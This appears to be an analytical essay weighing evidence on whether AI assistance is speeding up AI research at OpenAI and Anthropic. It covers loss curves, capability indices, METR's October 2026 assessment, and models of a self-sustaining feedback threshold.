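Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, which represents steady progress. Another was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The rest allowed progress to accelerate in different ways, and the most extreme was a hyperbola.

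Flexible curves can fit past data well and still predict poorly, so Epoch AI tested them on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, compared its predictions with the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether leaving out a few observations changed which curve did best.

The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the pair of lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. The single line did best on WeirdML V2, but that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

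Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, so the evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a clean break between two methods. The three measures also focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Reinforcement learning suits such tasks, and progress may have sped up less elsewhere.

The test can't show whether r rose, because it doesn't measure research input, and developers increased the computing power used for reinforcement learning and for answering questions around the same time. Progress didn't fade as it does within each method in the example above. That may be because reinforcement learning began with a small share of training compute, so developers could expand it much faster than their supply of chips grew. They can't do that for long once reinforcement learning takes up a large share.

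In the long-running LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist compares when progress sped up at different companies. The pace of improvement on the ECI roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024, when its first reasoning models appeared, but Anthropic's pace didn't roughly double until late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents, but nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have just adopted the same method as OpenAI later. The best models aren't improving at four times the original pace, as we might expect if coding agents had added a second speed-up on top of the first.

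This is a reasonable alternative, but the dates don't fit perfectly. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored almost eight points higher than its predecessor on Anthropic's version of the index, with no change in pretraining loss. Anthropic was therefore getting large gains from post-training well before late 2025, though it may not have used reinforcement learning at full scale until then.

### Two companies' loss curves

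Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so it is a separate measure of how fast methods are improving. The record that Pachocki released in November covers 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results in their analysis for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased model with an even lower loss. With other ways of fitting the trend, loss fell between 4 and 10 times as fast after the change, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

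A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives a loss of 0.902 for o3 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. This means the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 41% to 47%. At the earlier pace, that drop in loss would have taken more than six years.

These figures can't go straight into the formula for r, because loss isn't a measure of efficiency. Under a scaling law,

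yearly fall in loss = x × (loss − lowest possible loss) × growth rate of effective compute

where x is the exponent that sets how quickly loss falls as compute grows. As loss gets closer to its minimum, the same growth in effective compute reduces it by less. If x and the minimum stayed the same, a sevenfold faster fall would mean that effective compute was growing at least seven times as fast as before. Earlier estimates put the normal rate at about 2.6 log units a year, from larger training runs and better pretraining combined. Seven times that is 18 log units, or about 80-million-fold a year.

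That figure is implausible. More likely, OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually slowly before 2026, or new methods changed the scaling law. In either case, the sevenfold increase is a poor guide to how much r or research input has changed.

Some of the change could also come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not account for GPT-4o dividing text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so this difference could have hidden some early progress and made the later fall look steeper. Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

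Newer models may also have trained on more code, which would make them better at predicting code without making them better at everything else. Ivanov tested 19 open reasoning models on code, web text and other material in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026). Models that predicted one kind of text well usually predicted the others well too, and using only code made little difference to the results. This weakens the objection, but OpenAI may have changed its training data in ways that developers of open models did not.

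The ECI and METR's capability index show no matching acceleration in early 2026. Techkoll describes a possible explanation by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR, in a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. They suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning. OpenAI's models could have improved mainly in this ability for a while and then mainly in pretraining, which would keep the capability trend steady even as the pace of improvement in loss changed. If so, the steady trend is a real example of a chain of curves, in which one method takes over as another slows down.

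Ivanov's results also show how much progress can be overlooked when it is measured by loss. Among open reasoning models with the same loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year with release date, about half the pace at which the best open models improved.

Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published in December, has a less obvious bend. The table gives some of the values reported by 机器之心.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
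|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Best internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the best internal model, it fell by 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. However, comparing an unreleased model with released ones exaggerates the acceleration.

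According to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The speedup may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

### Four explanations for faster progress

Faster progress doesn't necessarily mean that research has become more productive. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the speedup must come from more research input or higher returns. If hiring and experimental compute haven't sped up, anyone who doubts that AI is doing much of the research should raise their estimate of r. That reasoning works for software progress, but a fall in loss can also come from larger training runs or research done years earlier.

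| Explanation | Effect on r | Effect on research input | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | None | None | Older methods do almost as well at the new scale |
| A backlog of earlier research | None over the whole period | None now, because the work came earlier | Internal records date the discoveries to earlier years, and progress later slows |
| Help from AI | None | Higher | Progress speeds up most in the work that AI has taken over |
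| Easier discoveries | Higher, perhaps temporarily | None | Each gain takes fewer hours of work and fewer experiments |

Larger training runs are a plausible part of the explanation for OpenAI. To check this, Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. Larger runs are a less likely explanation for Anthropic. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and thinks a developer could stay among the leaders without using more than 10^26 operations in any training run. More computing power for experiments, unlike larger training runs, would count as research input.

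LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, criticises METR's analysis for leaving out a backlog of research ideas. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas it had accumulated and used computing power it couldn't exploit before. All of that could happen without any change in r.

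If gw is right, the average over the whole period is more informative than either of METR's two lines. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by 0.143, or about 0.057 a year, which is about a third of the recent pace. On gw's account, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. It hadn't clearly slowed by November, when OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732, another 0.029 below Astra's.

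AI assistance is unlikely to have started the acceleration at OpenAI. The models released around February 2026 came out of earlier research, and in the OpenAI chart that Willison described, the median researcher was still spending almost nothing on agents that month. With a λ of 0.5, AI would also have had to increase research input 49-fold to make software progress seven times as fast. AI could have contributed much more to the models released later in the year, after researchers' use of agents had grown.

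Easier discoveries are the only explanation in the table that would raise r. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's faster progress in late 2025, though it redacted the details. A new method could raise r for a year or two by opening up many simple improvements, and an r measured during that time would be too high for a long-run forecast. To check whether discoveries had become easier, a company could record the work and computing power that went into each improvement, then compare improvements of equal size from before and after it adopted the method.

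The four explanations can all be true at once, and they may become harder to separate. Anthropic announced in late November that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays Anthropic's point that companies could use the time under a pretraining limit to look for better training methods. The first model trained afterwards might show a sudden gain from research done during the wait. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027, so the same models could benefit from both research accumulated during a delay and real help from AI.

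## Is AI research past the threshold now?

The simple threshold, an r above 1, applies once AI does all the research, because better software then supplies proportionally more researchers. People still do much of the work, so doubling algorithmic efficiency less than doubles research input. Even an r of 2 wouldn't make progress self-sustaining if AI contributed very little.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also works before full automation. With human labour and computing power held fixed, progress speeds itself up if

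r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Both responses are elasticities. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and 1% more efficiency produced 1% more research, the product of the two responses would be 1 and the condition would reduce to the simple threshold.

### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because they take both efficiency and research input to be tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and put its response to efficiency at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They have almost no evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so they calculate the response needed to reach the threshold, which is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

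For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would be past the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a rough estimate of what has happened. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but meeting the condition would have taken a 12-fold gain. Multiplying the three terms gives 0.56, so the feedback was a little over half as strong as it needed to be.

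The fourfold uplift is the weakest figure. It comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and Cunningham and colleagues call it very likely an overestimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that it's unclear what kind of uplift the survey measured. METR (2026) criticised another staff survey, in a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for its small sample and the wording of its questions. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4x to 2x.

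Output figures are hard to interpret too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that an eightfold rise still implies that coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

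The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions.

| Assumption | Strength of the feedback (threshold = 1) |
|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift over 16 points, r of 1 | 0.56 |
| Twofold uplift | 0.28 |
| Fourfold uplift for staff only, who have a 35% weight in research | 0.20 |
| Uplift of 1.2-fold over the first 8 points and 3.3-fold over the last 8 | 0.98 over the last 8 |
| Efficiency growing tenfold a year, so r is 2.1 | 1.18 |

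The third row matters because making staff faster doesn't add computing power for experiments. The fourth matters because the 9% is an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is rising, so the average could be well below the threshold while the latest models were close to it.

The figures in the last row, which seems to put AI research past the threshold, don't fit together well. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and training compute 4.5-fold, a response of 6.5 would add about 25 points a year to the best models' scores. But the best score on the public index rose by only about 16 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A response of about 4 would fit tenfold efficiency growth better, and it would lower the result to about 0.7.

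Their formula for the value of a more capable model supports the same conclusion. In that formula, one point is worth 15% only if AI labour makes up at least half of research spending, and they think its share is probably still low.

The calibration leaves out other feedback that could push the total above 1. Better models can make AI cheaper to run, which supplies more AI labour, and they can earn money to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think the first effect is currently weak, because agents in the NanoGPT contest soon stopped finding improvements, however much METR spent on them. The researchers expect the economic effects to be slower.

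Even if the condition held, AI might get better rapidly at the tasks that improve algorithms, where computers can check the results, but more slowly at most other work.

### More tasks and cheaper work

Tadepalli's model keeps the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed. Under those assumptions, progress eventually accelerates only if AI both takes over more research tasks and becomes cheaper to use for the tasks it already does.

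Each condition holds only if its returns parameter is above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so both conditions hold, though efficiency only barely does. If the efficiency return were about 6% lower, there would be no acceleration in the model.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges based on published evidence.

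| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli says the 49% isn't the probability that automated research would speed itself up, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published estimates, and those estimates come from past AI development rather than today's.

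The efficiency condition holds in 56% of simulations, but reasonable changes to the inputs would shift that share considerably. Dropping the lowest of the four efficiency estimates, which excludes scale-dependent improvements, would raise it to about 70%. Counting experimental compute as well as staff in research input would lower it to about 30%.

The capability estimate of 3.45 is uncertain because it depends on how research work divides between short and long tasks, which Tadepalli estimated from only 15 tasks that take skilled people more than four hours. Either including tasks of more than one hour or assuming that no research task can make up for another would lower the return to about 1.4. The median in the simulations is lower than 3.45, at 2.0, because the ranges include many such less favourable values.

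The simulations also can't account for experimental compute, which the model leaves out, or full automation, which it never reaches. In the model, AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as a gain in efficiency at that task.

Tadepalli's result and the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues could both be right if the feedback is too weak now but gets stronger as AI takes over more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback has been recently, when AI did only some of the research. Tadepalli's conditions describe the long run, as the share of tasks left to people approaches zero.

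### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave outsiders their best look so far at an AI company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

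METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

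Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and the same pace of progress before and after it. The internal models make that hard to believe, but a jump combined with a smaller speed-up remains possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace fit the data quite well.

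METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. The 80% is therefore a judgement by people who saw far more evidence than the public has.

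Anthropic's own figures were similar. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said publicly in August that AI wasn't yet doubling the speed of its research. The private version of the same report gave a central estimate of a speed-up just below two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

The result still surprised many people. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

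Anthropic's safety policy has a different threshold from the one for self-sustaining acceleration: progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this line. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in its assessment of Anthropic's Risk Report and didn't see the unredacted version. METR says in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed an early warning threshold.

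Feedback can more than double the pace of progress without making it self-sustaining. If the feedback has a strength of 0.56 and r is 1, a 1% gain in effective compute leads to enough extra research for another 0.56%, which leads to another 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If human research and training compute kept growing at their old rates, the pace of capability improvement would eventually level off at about 2.3 times its old rate.

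By the same arithmetic, a steady 1.9-fold speed-up needs a feedback strength of only 0.47, or 0.42 if AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed. METR's finding therefore fits feedback well short of the threshold, but it also fits stronger feedback whose effects have only begun to appear. We could distinguish the two cases by checking whether the pace was still rising, but a year of scattered scores is too little to tell. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but we don't yet know whether it does.

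### Did reinforcement learning arrive late?

The speed-up could have a simpler cause. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic got its gains from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did, METR may have measured a one-off change like OpenAI's in 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's change, because the agents weren't good enough yet.

This reading also explains why Anthropic caught up. Its models improved slightly faster than OpenAI's before either company sped up, and they again improved faster after both had.

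METR agrees that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it disagrees about what has kept progress fast since then. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration, and AI assistance could have become the main cause by October 2026, when researchers were using agents far more.

The estimated strength of the feedback depends heavily on how much of the extra speed we credit to AI. If AI accounted for 20% of it instead of 80%, AI would have made progress only about 1.2 times as fast, and the strength of the feedback would be about 0.15. METR saw internal measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning that might settle the question, but the public can't examine them in full.

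Future progress at both companies should provide a better test. If the whole effect came from adopting reinforcement learning, there is little reason to expect either company to speed up again. If AI assistance is now the main cause, both should speed up further as agents do more of the research. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling seven times faster, but that doesn't settle the question because OpenAI's ECI scores haven't shown a matching speedup.

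### Sooner is not the same as faster afterwards

Davidson's post of 12 November separates two conclusions that people have drawn from METR's assessment. One is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than they had thought. The other is that progress will keep accelerating once it does.

Davidson thinks the evidence for the first conclusion is strong. AI is already much better at research than Davidson had realised, and it is improving faster. This would be true even if r were well below 1.

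For the second conclusion, Davidson follows the feedback through three stages and considers what METR's findings imply for each.

| Stage | Davidson's view after METR's assessment |
|---|---|
| More capable models supply more research labour | Much stronger than expected |
| More research labour produces more total research effort | Stronger than expected, but computing power could still become a bottleneck |
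| More research effort produces more capable models | Slightly stronger than expected |

The first two stages together make up the response that Cunningham and colleagues couldn't measure. The last stage combines r with the response of capability to efficiency. Because the stages multiply, revising each one upward by 20% would raise the feedback from 0.56 to 0.97.

Davidson argues that the pace of progress couldn't have doubled if a fixed supply of experiments strictly limited research, since growth in labour has sped up but growth in computing power has not. A rough calculation supports this argument against the most pessimistic views. Effective compute had been growing by about 2.6 log units a year, 1.5 from larger training runs and 1.1 from better software. If the total now grows 1.9 times as fast and training runs still grow at their earlier rate, software must be improving about three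 times as fast as before.

Crediting AI with 80% of the increase means it made software progress about 2.7 times as fast. If labour and computing power are weighted equally, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them allows at most a twofold speed-up. METR's figures would therefore rule out 0.5, but not 0.67, which allows up to a fourfold speed-up. The calculation also assumes that better software hasn't reduced the computing power experiments need, and it fails if reinforcement learning caused most of the speed-up.

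Davidson always found it more plausible that bottlenecks would appear only after labour had grown much further, and a doubling of the pace is little evidence against that. It also doesn't show what would happen if training runs stopped growing and researchers could no longer rely on methods that work best at new scales. METR found no obvious bottleneck, which is evidence against both possibilities, but only over the next year or so.

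The last stage is revised up slightly because some of the recent speed-up seems to have come from progress becoming easier, as with reinforcement learning. The revision should be larger for anyone who doubts METR's 80% figure, though a burst of easy discoveries may not last.

Davidson therefore updates moderately towards accelerating progress, and is less confident of it than the AI Futures Project. Davidson says it "still could go either way". Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even without lasting acceleration, and doubts that the world could handle that.
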